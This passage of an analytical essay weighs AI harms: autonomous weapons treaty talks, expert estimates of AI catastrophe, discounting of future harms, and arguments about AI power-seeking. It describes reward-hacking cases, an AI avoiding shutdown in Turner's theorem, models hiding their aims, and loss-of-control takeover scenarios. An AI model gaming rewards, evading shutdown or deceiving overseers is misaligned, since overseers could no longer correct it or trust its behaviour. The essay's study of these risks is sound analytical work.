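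The loss of human control over force would come from operational systems, which Horowitz links most directly to the existential risks that Stephen Hawking and others had raised. In 2016 he knew of no such systems, even in development, and doubted that militaries would trust an algorithm with planning. The idea has since moved closer to official policy. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating a whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Even if the machines worked as instructed, people could lose control if officers kept approving plans that arrived too fast to check.

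### Could they save civilian lives?

Some scholars think autonomous weapons would make war less cruel. Human soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of rage, revenge or exhaustion. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines without these weaknesses could kill fewer civilians. If that is right, a ban would lead to more deaths, and the years of campaigning for one would have done harm.

The argument is sound only for a machine that reliably tells soldiers from civilians. Horowitz expects such weapons to discriminate perfectly "according to their programming", but a drone programmed to hit anything that moves would also meet that standard. Harpy will destroy the type of radar it is programmed to target, whether the radar is on a military base or on top of a school.

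Hardly any evidence exists on either side. Horowitz called the question empirical but said convincing evidence was hard to gather because the weapons generally did not exist yet. The ICRC replies that the most technologically sophisticated wars of today have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" and no better outcomes for civilians. That is a fair answer to sellers who promise that technology will make war clean, but it does little to refute Arkin, since people still chose most of the targets in those wars and might have caused as much destruction with older weapons. A proper test would compare civilian deaths per strike for piloted and autonomous drones against similar targets. Nobody has even published how well the quadcopters in the Ukrainian trial performed compared with human pilots.

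### Where the law stands at the end of 2026

No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons, but the general laws of war apply to them. States have discussed for more than ten years whether to add rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for particular weapons. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked governments to finish a binding agreement by 2026 (Global Issues, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

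Governments missed that deadline without starting to negotiate. The CCW's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026, and most states wanted a mandate for a binding protocol. The count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, includes states that were merely open to negotiating one. But the CCW works by consensus, so any government can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology.

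Løvold (2026), who wants a treaty, describes the last night of the talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The majority gave up one demand after another. By about two in the morning, the draft no longer promised a treaty and promised only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

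An expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The president has a point, since the group now has a text to produce and a deadline, but Russia and the United States can still veto the result.

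The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale of use. Such rules would probably allow ship defences but would rule out a drone that attacks anything in an area.

American policy on autonomous weapons rests on a 2012 Pentagon directive. The latest revision recorded in the Congressional Research Service's primer is from January 2023. The Department of Defense summarises the directive's main requirement as designing these weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The requirement covers both design and use, and much depends on what counts as appropriate. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. That month a Senate committee backed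 a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgment requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Diplomats have until 2028 to agree on a text, and the Pentagon is meanwhile building the organisation to use these weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

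### Why a small harm can be the urgent one

The case for acting now depends on how much harder the weapons will be to limit later. The ICRC's main precedent is CCW Protocol IV, which prohibited blinding laser weapons before their use became widespread. An army gives up little by renouncing a weapon it doesn't have. Once factories produce the weapon and officers have built their tactics around it, a ban takes away something the army relies on, and a government at war is unlikely to agree to that.

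The ban on blinding lasers is a weaker precedent than it looks, because armies could do without those lasers fairly easily, whereas a drone that still works when the enemy jams its radio link is very useful. The ICRC's other examples of success include the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which states adopted after using the weapons for decades. Late bans are therefore possible, but mines killed and injured people in the meantime. It is also hard to write good rules for a technology that few people understand yet.

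When a policy starts can matter more than how much harm is happening now, as an invented example shows. Suppose one kind of AI harm hurts 1,000 people a year, and a programme would spare a tenth of them whenever it began. Delaying it by two years would leave 200 more people harmed. Suppose also that autonomous weapons kill five people a year now but will kill 2,000 a year for two decades once they spread. A treaty agreed before they spread would prevent a tenth of those 40,000 deaths, or 4,000, while a later treaty would prevent only a fiftieth, or 800. Agreeing the treaty late would therefore mean 3,200 more deaths. Even if every harm counts as much as a death, that is sixteen times the loss from delaying the other programme.

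That comparison assumes the early treaty happens. If paying for diplomacy now raises the chance of an early treaty by less than one in sixteen, the money does more good in the other programme. After November 2026 a sceptic could reasonably think the increase is smaller than that, at least for talks in which Russia has a veto. Løvold thinks states that want rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. States took that route for landmines and cluster munitions, and neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would be easier to get, but it would prevent fewer of the deaths.

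## How likely are catastrophes from advanced AI, and how soon?

Published estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2030 run from 0.01% to more than 20%. The gap is partly due to different definitions of catastrophe. The low estimates are for events that kill around 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, while the high ones count a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe. The rest of the gap reflects disagreement about what advanced AI systems will do, how soon they will arrive, and whether people will be able to correct mistakes in time.

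### Three routes to catastrophe

Misuse requires the fewest assumptions, because the AI doesn't need aims of its own. A company builds a model that can help design a pathogen or write malware. Someone who wants to cause mass harm gets round its safeguards and uses it to make up for skills they lack. The attack then has to get past any existing defences.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks defenders will keep up with attackers. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses an interview in which he argues that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and that personal AI assistants will block manipulative messages much as spam filters do. His argument is plausible for malware and propaganda, since both sides can use the same tools. It is less reassuring about pathogens, because an attacker needs to release one only once, while defenders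 have to develop a vaccine and get it to billions of people.

Power can become concentrated without any attack or malfunction if a few companies or governments control the best AI systems, use them to gain money and influence, and spend these on better systems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument that this could be hard to reverse. Those in power currently depend on other people's labour and consent, so people can strike, shop elsewhere or vote them out. These threats weaken as AI takes over more of the work. The process would probably be gradual, which would give voters time to resist it but make it hard to tell when they should.

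In the loss-of-control scenario, the AI system itself causes the harm. Häggström (2024) argues in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that a machine could be far better than people at the skills needed to take over the world, and that developers may build one fairly soon. Unless they make sure that its goals match human values, it may develop other goals and put them ahead of human welfare. Häggström answers the common objection that a language model can only produce text by arguing that it could act in the physical world by deceiving or persuading people.

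The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, works from a more detailed version by Joe Carlsmith, which makes six claims about the world by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
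4. Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem grows until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends on all six claims, so modest doubts about each one compound. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe by this route is 26%. At 50% each, it is under 2%.

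### Would a misaligned AI want that much power?

Thorstad disputes instrumental convergence, the idea behind the third and fourth claims. Money, computing power and staying switched on would help an agent achieve almost any goal, so supporters of the idea expect agents with all sorts of goals to pursue them.

Thorstad objects that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Most people could use more money, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An AI system might likewise find power useful and even seek some of it. To cause a catastrophe on purpose, it would have to want power so much that it was willing to permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad thinks advocates have argued well that power is useful but have not shown that AI systems would want it that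 much.

The main evidence that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe comes from training failures. Developers often reward a system for something that only roughly matches what they want. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to open chests with keys and then, when keys were plentiful, collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such mistakes will continue but doubts that they will become catastrophic. A system can be misaligned without being dangerous, for example if it slightly overvalues green tea.

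Thorstad also points out that many of these examples come from very simple systems, while language models have learned a great deal about human values. Thorstad tested this by telling GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Thorstad then asked whether it would give every person tumours to speed up the research, and the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

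A reassuring answer from an AI system is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do. A system can know what people consider wrong without caring about it, as Häggström has argued against other critics. A system hiding its aims would also give a reassuring answer, and Thorstad concedes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce it.

Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents will tend to seek power. Thorstad examines an influential result by Alexander Turner and colleagues from 2021. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it a reward. The agent's power in state s depends on how good a future it can reach from there:

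power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward from the best available plan. R(s) is the reward for the current state, which Turner and colleagues subtract because power should only reflect the ability to shape the future. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

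Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options gives an agent at least as much power under most ways of assigning rewards. For example, an agent that cares only about where it ends up might choose between shutting down, which leads to a single final state, and entering a room that offers three. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. In 18 of them, the best state is in the room, so the agent avoids shutdown.

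Thorstad points out that a system could avoid shutdown without coming close to disempowering humanity. We also can't learn much about which goals a trained system is likely to have by counting reward assignments. There are many more ways to harm an old lady crossing the street than to help her, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

Thorstad adds that if the theorem predicted behaviour, developers could easily use it to remove the danger. They could replace the shutdown state with a "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. In the example above, a Dreamland with nine final states would contain the best state three times out of four, so most agents would go there and stay. If a clever agent wouldn't go there, because it would see that the nine states are much alike, then counting states is not a good guide to its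 behaviour.

These objections badly weaken the theorem as an argument for catastrophe, but they don't show that catastrophe is unlikely. Thorstad also looks for proof that a wide range of intelligent agents would go to catastrophic lengths, which is more than Carlsmith's argument requires, since its fourth claim is only about some of them. If companies run millions of AI agents, a few with bad goals could cause a catastrophe unless people or other AI systems stop them. The objections also don't apply to misuse or the concentration of power, where people supply the motive.

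Thorstad thinks the doubts should still influence priorities. Many supporters of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, consider AI the leading existential risk of this century. If the main argument for ranking AI first is weak, then work on present harms from AI, and on other problems such as poverty and global health, becomes relatively more attractive.

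### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri and colleagues quantified these dangers with a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 AI risks in three rounds, and 214 of them completed all three. Participants needed at least two years' relevant experience or three substantive research contributions, and each estimated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about.

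For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something supposedly comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) explains that five years was short enough to avoid speculation about the distant future and long enough to include emerging risks.

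The experts did this for two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumed no additional measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations" assumed that governments and organisations would make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks that the experts rated most severe overall.

| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigation |
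|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 7% |

The intervals overlap so much that the first four rows could easily be in a different order. The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident, so an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong in either of the first two rows. MIT Sloan therefore warns against combining the figures. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, which would add up to at least 180%.

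The experts gave a probability of about 17% under business as usual, and 9% with mitigation, to AI that pursues its own goals against human ones, the risk closest to the loss-of-control argument. So they took loss of control seriously but did not consider it the most likely cause of catastrophe by 2030.

Discrimination and loss of privacy did not make the top five, but the experts still gave each a 5% to 10% probability of catastrophe, even with mitigation. The threshold was very high. Discrimination counted as catastrophic only if it amounted to "systemic oppression at global scale", and loss of privacy only if it was worldwide or involved a total surveillance state. One expert on discrimination gave substantial harm a probability of 70%, severe harm 30% and catastrophe 0%. Most of the harm that people expect from biased algorithms falls in these middle levels, so a ranking by the probability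 of catastrophe mostly leaves it out. Even the Dutch benefits scandal would not count as a catastrophe if we measure the loss by the €11.3 billion budgeted for it. That amount falls between severe losses, which end at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which start at $100 billion.

Mitigation reduced the expected severity of every risk, but by different amounts. The probability of catastrophe from competitive dynamics, in which AI developers or states race each other and cut corners on safety, fell by more than half. For environmental harm, it fell only from 17% to 12%, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The probability stayed above 10% for five risks: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

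These reductions are a poor substitute for estimates of r, the share of the expected harm that money would remove. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations briefly, so each expert may have imagined a different set of policies, and nobody asked what the policies would cost. A large drop might mean that a risk is easy to reduce, that work on it has already begun, or that the original figure was high and had further to fall.

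### Loose definitions and worried experts

Any scale that covers 24 risks has to equate very different harms, and this one does so roughly. It equates $100 billion in losses with a million deaths, which values each death at $100,000, far less than rich governments will spend to prevent one. MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, told experts to rate each risk by the highest level that any type of harm reached, so a purely financial loss could make a risk count as catastrophic.

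An expert quoted in PPC Land pointed out that if 200 graphic designers each lost a year's pay of $50,000, that would already count as substantial harm. By the same reasoning, the same loss for two million workers would count as a catastrophe. That would be a serious problem, but few people would consider it as bad as a pandemic that kills a million. The scale can also understate harm. Saeri and colleagues concede that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

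Self-selection probably pushed the estimates up. Some experts volunteered through a public form, and of the 826 the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, only 163 completed the survey. People who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer for such a study, and people who specialise in a risk may be more worried about it than others.

Self-selection can distort a survey's average. Suppose half of a field puts the probability of a catastrophe at 2% and the other half puts it at 20%, for a true average of 11%. If the more worried half is three times as likely to take part, the survey's average will be 15.5%. That is a large error for anyone dividing a budget. But if everyone in the field put the probability at 0.1%, self-selection could not raise the average to 20%, so a high average means that at least some experts believe the probability is high.

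An average estimate can hide how few experts think a catastrophe is likely. If four experts say 2% and one says 90%, the average is nearly 20%, which none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe is, so the averages do not represent a consensus.

One question in the study avoided the problem of specialists rating their own subject by asking all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most from the full list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization with 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities got 21.6%. The high ranking of these risks therefore doesn't come only from experts who specialize in them. But overreliance on AI came eighth on this question and only twentieth for severity, so experts' concern about a risk doesn't depend only on how severe they expect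 it to be.

### Why forecasting tournaments gave much lower figures

In forecasting tournaments, participants estimate the probabilities of future events and often try to persuade each other. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, roughly 60 to 2,000 times lower than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Their own definition of a catastrophe requires one million deaths, or a set level of financial loss or harm to democracy. The tournament definition they compare it with required 800 million deaths and had no such alternatives.

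The difference in death tolls alone could explain the gap. If every tenfold increase in deaths made a catastrophe four times less likely, one with 800 million deaths would be about 56 times less likely than one with a million, and 21.5% would become about 0.4%. With a factor of 14 instead of four, it would become 0.01%. Nobody knows the real rate of decline, so these calculations show only that both sets of estimates could be right. If much of the 21.5% comes from outcomes without mass deaths, an even slower decline would reconcile the estimates.

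The estimates also depend on the time limit. Participants in one of these contests, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, gave human extinction from AI a probability of roughly 3% over the century. This is about nine times the highest tournament estimate for 2030, even though that estimate was for a much less severe outcome.

Some of the gap may come from who made the estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, did. That is a reason to lower the Delphi estimates somewhat. But superforecasters earned their record on questions that were settled within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues also say that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but that is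 a loose standard, since estimates of 2% and 20% would meet it.

### How soon could such systems arrive?

Estimates of when advanced AI will arrive have shortened a great deal in ten years. None of the researchers in Etzioni's 2016 survey expected superintelligence within a decade. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a detailed forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that would quickly and radically change nearly every part of society. Cotra's median estimate was that it would arrive in about three decades. According to Häggström, many estimates had dropped below ten years by 2024, and people closer to the AI companies in and around San Francisco tended to give shorter ones. Those people may know more than outsiders, but they also have reasons to believe in their own products.

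Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

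Matching people at AI research would be an especially important milestone, because systems that did so could help build better ones. Häggström thinks that progress could then become orders of magnitude faster. It is less clear that success in mathematics will carry over to AI research so quickly, because a computer can easily check a proof, whereas testing a new way to train a model may take expensive experiments.

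Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published later that month, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI would improve so rapidly that it surpassed every human expert. So even someone who thinks full automation is more than a decade away can see a substantial chance of dramatic change within the Delphi study's five years.

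These dates are for capabilities, and a capable system might not cause a catastrophe. If Erdil's 20% is right and such a system would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk from that scenario is 1%. The Delphi experts gave their last answers a year before Patel and Erdil spoke, and some may now answer differently.

Häggström thinks these risks should no longer be called "long-term", because many leading experts think the crucial breakthrough may come this decade. Using the term for such an event "invites confusion", since an official who hears it may reasonably assume that the problem can wait until after the next election. The Delphi study illustrates Häggström's point about the term, because it asked about discrimination and misaligned AI over the same five years.

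If Erdil is right, full automation is as likely to come after 2040 as before, so some of these risks may turn out to be long-term. But anyone who uses "long-term" to mean "later" is relying on a forecast that many experts reject.

### What are the two sides disagreeing about?

Koçak and colleagues studied why people disagree about AI risk by analysing interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which features many AI researchers and executives. They used several language models to break each argument into its premises and classify these as definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, or values. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

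The researchers compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them. The figure was 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships. But the opposing sides rarely disagreed about current facts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the state of the technology and consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

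Time will settle the question of speed. The question of recovery is harder, because fixing small failures doesn't prove that people could fix a large one. Debate alone seems to do little, since an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months produced hardly any agreement. Values and definitions played a larger part in the debate about AI companions, so better measurements may do even less to settle it. Huberman, one of the podcast's guests, doesn't dispute figures showing reduced loneliness, but questions whether a relationship with an artificial partner provides the good those figures are meant to measure.

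All of this comes from a single podcast with a technical slant, and the language models had to infer the 42.5% of value judgements that speakers left unstated. The five types of premise also don't include a separate type for standards of evidence, meaning how strong an argument must be before people should act on it, even though the two sides apply very different standards. Yampolskiy argues that controlling superintelligence permanently would require software that stays free of bugs for a hundred years or more, and he counts anything less than a guarantee as failure. LeCun is content to develop AI gradually and fix problems as they appear.

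Thorstad and Häggström similarly disagree about how much proof a warning of extinction needs, and they could do so even if they agreed on every fact about today's models. Thorstad thinks that a claim as strong as catastrophic power-seeking needs an equally strong argument, and that governments have acted without one. Häggström admits that nobody has proved that superintelligent AI would develop dangerous goals, but thinks we would be foolish to ignore the possibility.

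## Should a harm count for less because it comes later?

Governments usually count a cost or benefit for less the later it arrives. Economists call this discounting, and the discount rate sets how quickly the weight falls. At 3% a year, £103 next year counts the same as £100 today. Discounting determines D, the weight for later harms in the formula for expected harm averted.

A discount rate combines several reasons for caring less about later effects. Some of them apply to money but not to lives, and one is a moral claim that many philosophers reject.

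### Where the rate comes from

The standard formula is the Ramsey rule, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. Delta (δ) covers both pure time preference, which gives later welfare less weight merely because it is later, and the chance that a catastrophe will leave nobody to benefit. Eta (η) measures how fast extra income loses value as people get richer.

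The derivation of the rule starts with the welfare that one more pound gives someone who consumes c a year. Economists commonly assume that this is proportional to c^(−η). If η is 1, someone who consumes twice as much gains half as much welfare from the pound. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) applies the same idea to people alive today when it values an extra £1,000 more highly for a poor household than for a rich one.

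Now suppose the pound arrives t years later. Consumption has grown from c to c × e^(gt), so the pound adds only e^(−ηgt) times as much welfare as it would today. Time preference and the chance of catastrophe multiply this by a further e^(−δt). The overall weight is therefore

e^(−δt) × e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

which is the weight of a pound discounted at a rate of δ + ηg.

HM Treasury's guidance *Discounting* (February 2026) put pure time preference at 0.5%, the allowance for catastrophe at 1%, η at 1 and g at 2%. Adding the first two to the product of η and g gives a discount rate of 3.5%, more than half of which comes from the assumption that people in the future will be richer.

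That assumption is a forecast, and transformative AI could make it badly wrong. With an η of 1.25 and a δ of 0.5%, the discount rate would be 13% if AI raised growth to 10% a year, and a loss of £1 in 20 years would count as 9p today. If AI instead damaged the economy so much that consumption shrank by 2% a year, the rate would be −2% and the same loss would count as £1.50. Financial harms from AI would then deserve more weight if they came later, because they would fall on poorer people.

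### Why deaths are different from money

The growth term makes good sense for financial losses. Suppose a tax office wrongly demands €20,000 from a low-income family today, and another office makes the same demand, adjusted for inflation, in 50 years. If incomes grow by 1.5% a year, the later family will have about twice the income. With an η of 1.25, the growth term alone gives the later debt 39% of the weight of the earlier one.

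Someone who dies in 50 years still loses the rest of their life, however rich society has become. HM Treasury therefore left the growth term out of its discount rate for effects on health and life, which made the rate 1.5% instead of 3.5%.

Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, recommend a different method with a similar result. Officials would convert health effects into money and discount them at the normal rate, but would raise the value of health each year as incomes grow. If people will pay ε% more to avoid a given risk of death when their income rises by 1%, the effective discount rate for deaths is

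δ + (η − ε)g

The growth term disappears if ε equals η. Freeman and Groom say that raising the value of health by about 2% a year could be an acceptable default, but they want the Treasury to estimate ε properly. With a normal discount rate of 3%, that default would discount deaths at about 1% a year.

Some economists have another reason to discount deaths. In 1983 Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin pointed out that if a government discounts costs but not lives, it can always make a life-saving programme look better by postponing it. Suppose £1 million saves ten lives today. If the government invests the money at 3%, it can save 10.3 lives next year and 10.6 the year after, so it never has a reason to start. Discounting lives at the same rate as costs removes the problem.

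But their argument is about how many lives money can save at different times, and a later death could still be just as bad as an earlier one. The argument also assumes that lives can still be saved later at the same price. If rules on autonomous weapons become much harder to agree on once armies rely on those weapons, a government has a reason to start now even if it doesn't discount later deaths at all.

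### A million deaths at three rates

We find the present weight of a harm t years away by dividing it by (1 + r)^t, where r is the annual discount rate. The table shows the results for one million deaths.

| When the deaths occur | 1% a year | 3% a year | 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | 905,000 | 744,000 | 508,000 |
| In 30 years | 742,000 | 412,000 | 131,000 |
| In 100 years | 370,000 | 52,000 | 1,150 |

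Choosing an annual discount rate of 1% rather than 7% changes the weight of deaths 100 years from now by a factor of about 320, but changes the weight of deaths ten years from now by less than a factor of two. A government that used 7% would rather prevent 1,200 deaths today than a million in 100 years.

The discount rate can decide whether a harm a century away deserves any attention, but it matters much less for a catastrophe that people expect within a decade. Expert estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 differ by a factor of 60 or more, even if much of that gap comes from differing definitions. Discounting does little to justify putting present harms ahead of such a catastrophe, so anyone who wants to do that has to argue that the catastrophe is improbable or hard to prevent.

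The discount rate becomes important again if the catastrophe is extinction, because extinction would also prevent everything good that might have happened afterwards. At a discount rate of r, a benefit of one unit every year forever has a present value of about 1/r. At 3%, the whole future is worth about 33 years of present benefits, and at 1%, about 100. At zero, the total has no limit, so the result depends on how many future people there may be.

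Discounting also reduces the weight of some harms that people think of as present. If a ten-year-old from a family caught up in the Dutch benefits scandal earns less at 50 as a result, a 3% discount rate cuts that loss to 31% of its undiscounted value. A high rate therefore favours the immediate effects of algorithmic bias over both its lasting effects and distant catastrophes.

### Is it wrong to prefer the present?

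Pure time preference is the most disputed part of the formula. Ramsey himself left it out. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from an impartial point of view, the value of a person's happiness does not depend on when they live.

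Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, developed the case against discounting later harms in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He pointed out that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. He also compared time with distance. Someone who shoots an arrow into a wood and wounds a stranger is not excused because the stranger was far away, and Parfit thought a long delay before the injury would be no better an excuse.

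Parfit accepted that later effects are often less certain and that later people may be richer, but thought we should account for those facts directly. Discounting harms by a fixed percentage each year is a poor substitute, because predictions don't all become less reliable at the same rate. For example, we can predict how long radioactive waste with a known half-life will be dangerous, but the effects of a new social media app may be hard to predict a year ahead.

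The economist Kenneth Arrow probably made the best argument on the other side. In *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999), he found it reasonable to treat all generations alike but worried that this would require people alive today to make enormous sacrifices. Money they invest can benefit a great many later generations, so if every generation counts equally, almost any sacrifice seems worthwhile.

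Giving future welfare full weight can require people to save most of their income. Suppose they live entirely on the returns from their wealth, which earns 5% a year. Under the Ramsey rule, their consumption should grow at (5% − δ)/η a year, and they must save enough for their wealth to grow at the same rate. If they don't discount future welfare (δ = 0) and η is 1.25, the growth rate is 4% and they must save 80% of their income. If δ is 2%, the growth rate is 2.4% and they save 48%. Arrow concluded that people may give their own interests some extra weight, even though an impartial observer would not.

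Parfit argued that if morality would demand too much, we should say that nobody has to sacrifice more than a certain amount. We need not pretend that later suffering matters less. I think he is right about deaths, since a discount rate lowers the weight of a future death even when preventing it would require almost no sacrifice.

Arrow's worry also has less force when the budget is fixed. However a research council divides £100 million between algorithmic bias and catastrophic risk, it isn't asking taxpayers for more. People harmed by biased software this year may still go without help, but that is a reason to consider who they are and how badly off they are.

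Other defenders of pure time preference appeal to what people choose. In the York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion among health economists, Matthew Taylor points out that children count down the days to their birthday and adults put off going to the dentist. If citizens prefer benefits sooner, a democratic government arguably should too.

But someone who puts off the dentist will have the toothache themselves, while a voter who puts off a safety measure may leave the harm to people who had no vote. People are also less impatient about their health than the dentist example suggests. Taylor's colleague Hayden Holmes says many would accept somewhat worse health today for better health later in life.

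CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, told the British review that pure time preference should be zero, because any higher value favours present generations in a way that is "difficult to justify morally". Freeman and Groom kept it at 0.5%, citing the best available evidence and expert opinion, though they concede that there are few good estimates of what society prefers.

These two positions are closer than the moral argument makes them seem. Discounted at 0.5% a year, a death in ten years has 95% of the weight of a death today, and a death in 100 years has 61%. Most of the difference between a low official rate and a high one comes from growth, risk and the choice between private and public rates of return.

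### Why uncertainty makes the rate decline

Nobody knows the right discount rate for the next century. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that this uncertainty is a reason to use a lower rate for more distant effects.

Suppose the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A million deaths 100 years from now would count as about 370,000 deaths today at 1% and 1,150 at 7%, so their expected weight is the average of the two, about 185,000. A single rate of 1.7% would give the same answer, while the average rate, 4%, would give only about 20,000. The equivalent single rate is 3.5% over ten years and 1.2% over 300 years. It approaches the lowest rate that might be right because the 7% case contributes less to the average the further ahead we look.

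The economist Christian Gollier found a puzzle in this reasoning. If we average the possible future values of an investment, instead of the possible present values of a future benefit, the highest rate has the most influence and the equivalent discount rate rises over time. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in 2010 by accounting for how much people value money under each possible rate, and they still concluded that the discount rate should decline.

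The decline also depends on the uncertainty being persistent. If the rate switched randomly between 1% and 7% from year to year, the highs and lows would mostly cancel out over a century. Freeman and Groom tested this with British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary ups and downs in growth were too small and short-lived to produce much of a decline. They found a substantial decline only when they allowed for the possibility of a long period of slower growth. On that basis, they estimate that the rate should fall by 0.75 percentage points over 100 years, which is less than the previous British guidance assumed.

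### What governments use

On 28 October 2026, HM Treasury updated the discounting guidance in *The Green Book* (2013), the manual British officials use to judge whether public projects are worth their cost. According to the University of York (2026), the government cut the main discount rate from 3.5% to 3%, promised to reassess it every five years, and accepted 15 of a review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

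Freeman and Groom reached 3% in several steps. They lowered g to 1.5%, because growth has been slower than the old guidance assumed, and raised η to 1.25. They also subtracted 0.5% for rare economic disasters, since the possibility of a severe slump gives people a reason to save. With pure time preference at 0.5%, the result was 1.875%. They rounded this to 2% after comparing it with survey answers, foreign guidance and the returns on inflation-linked government bonds, and then added 1% for the risk of a typical project.

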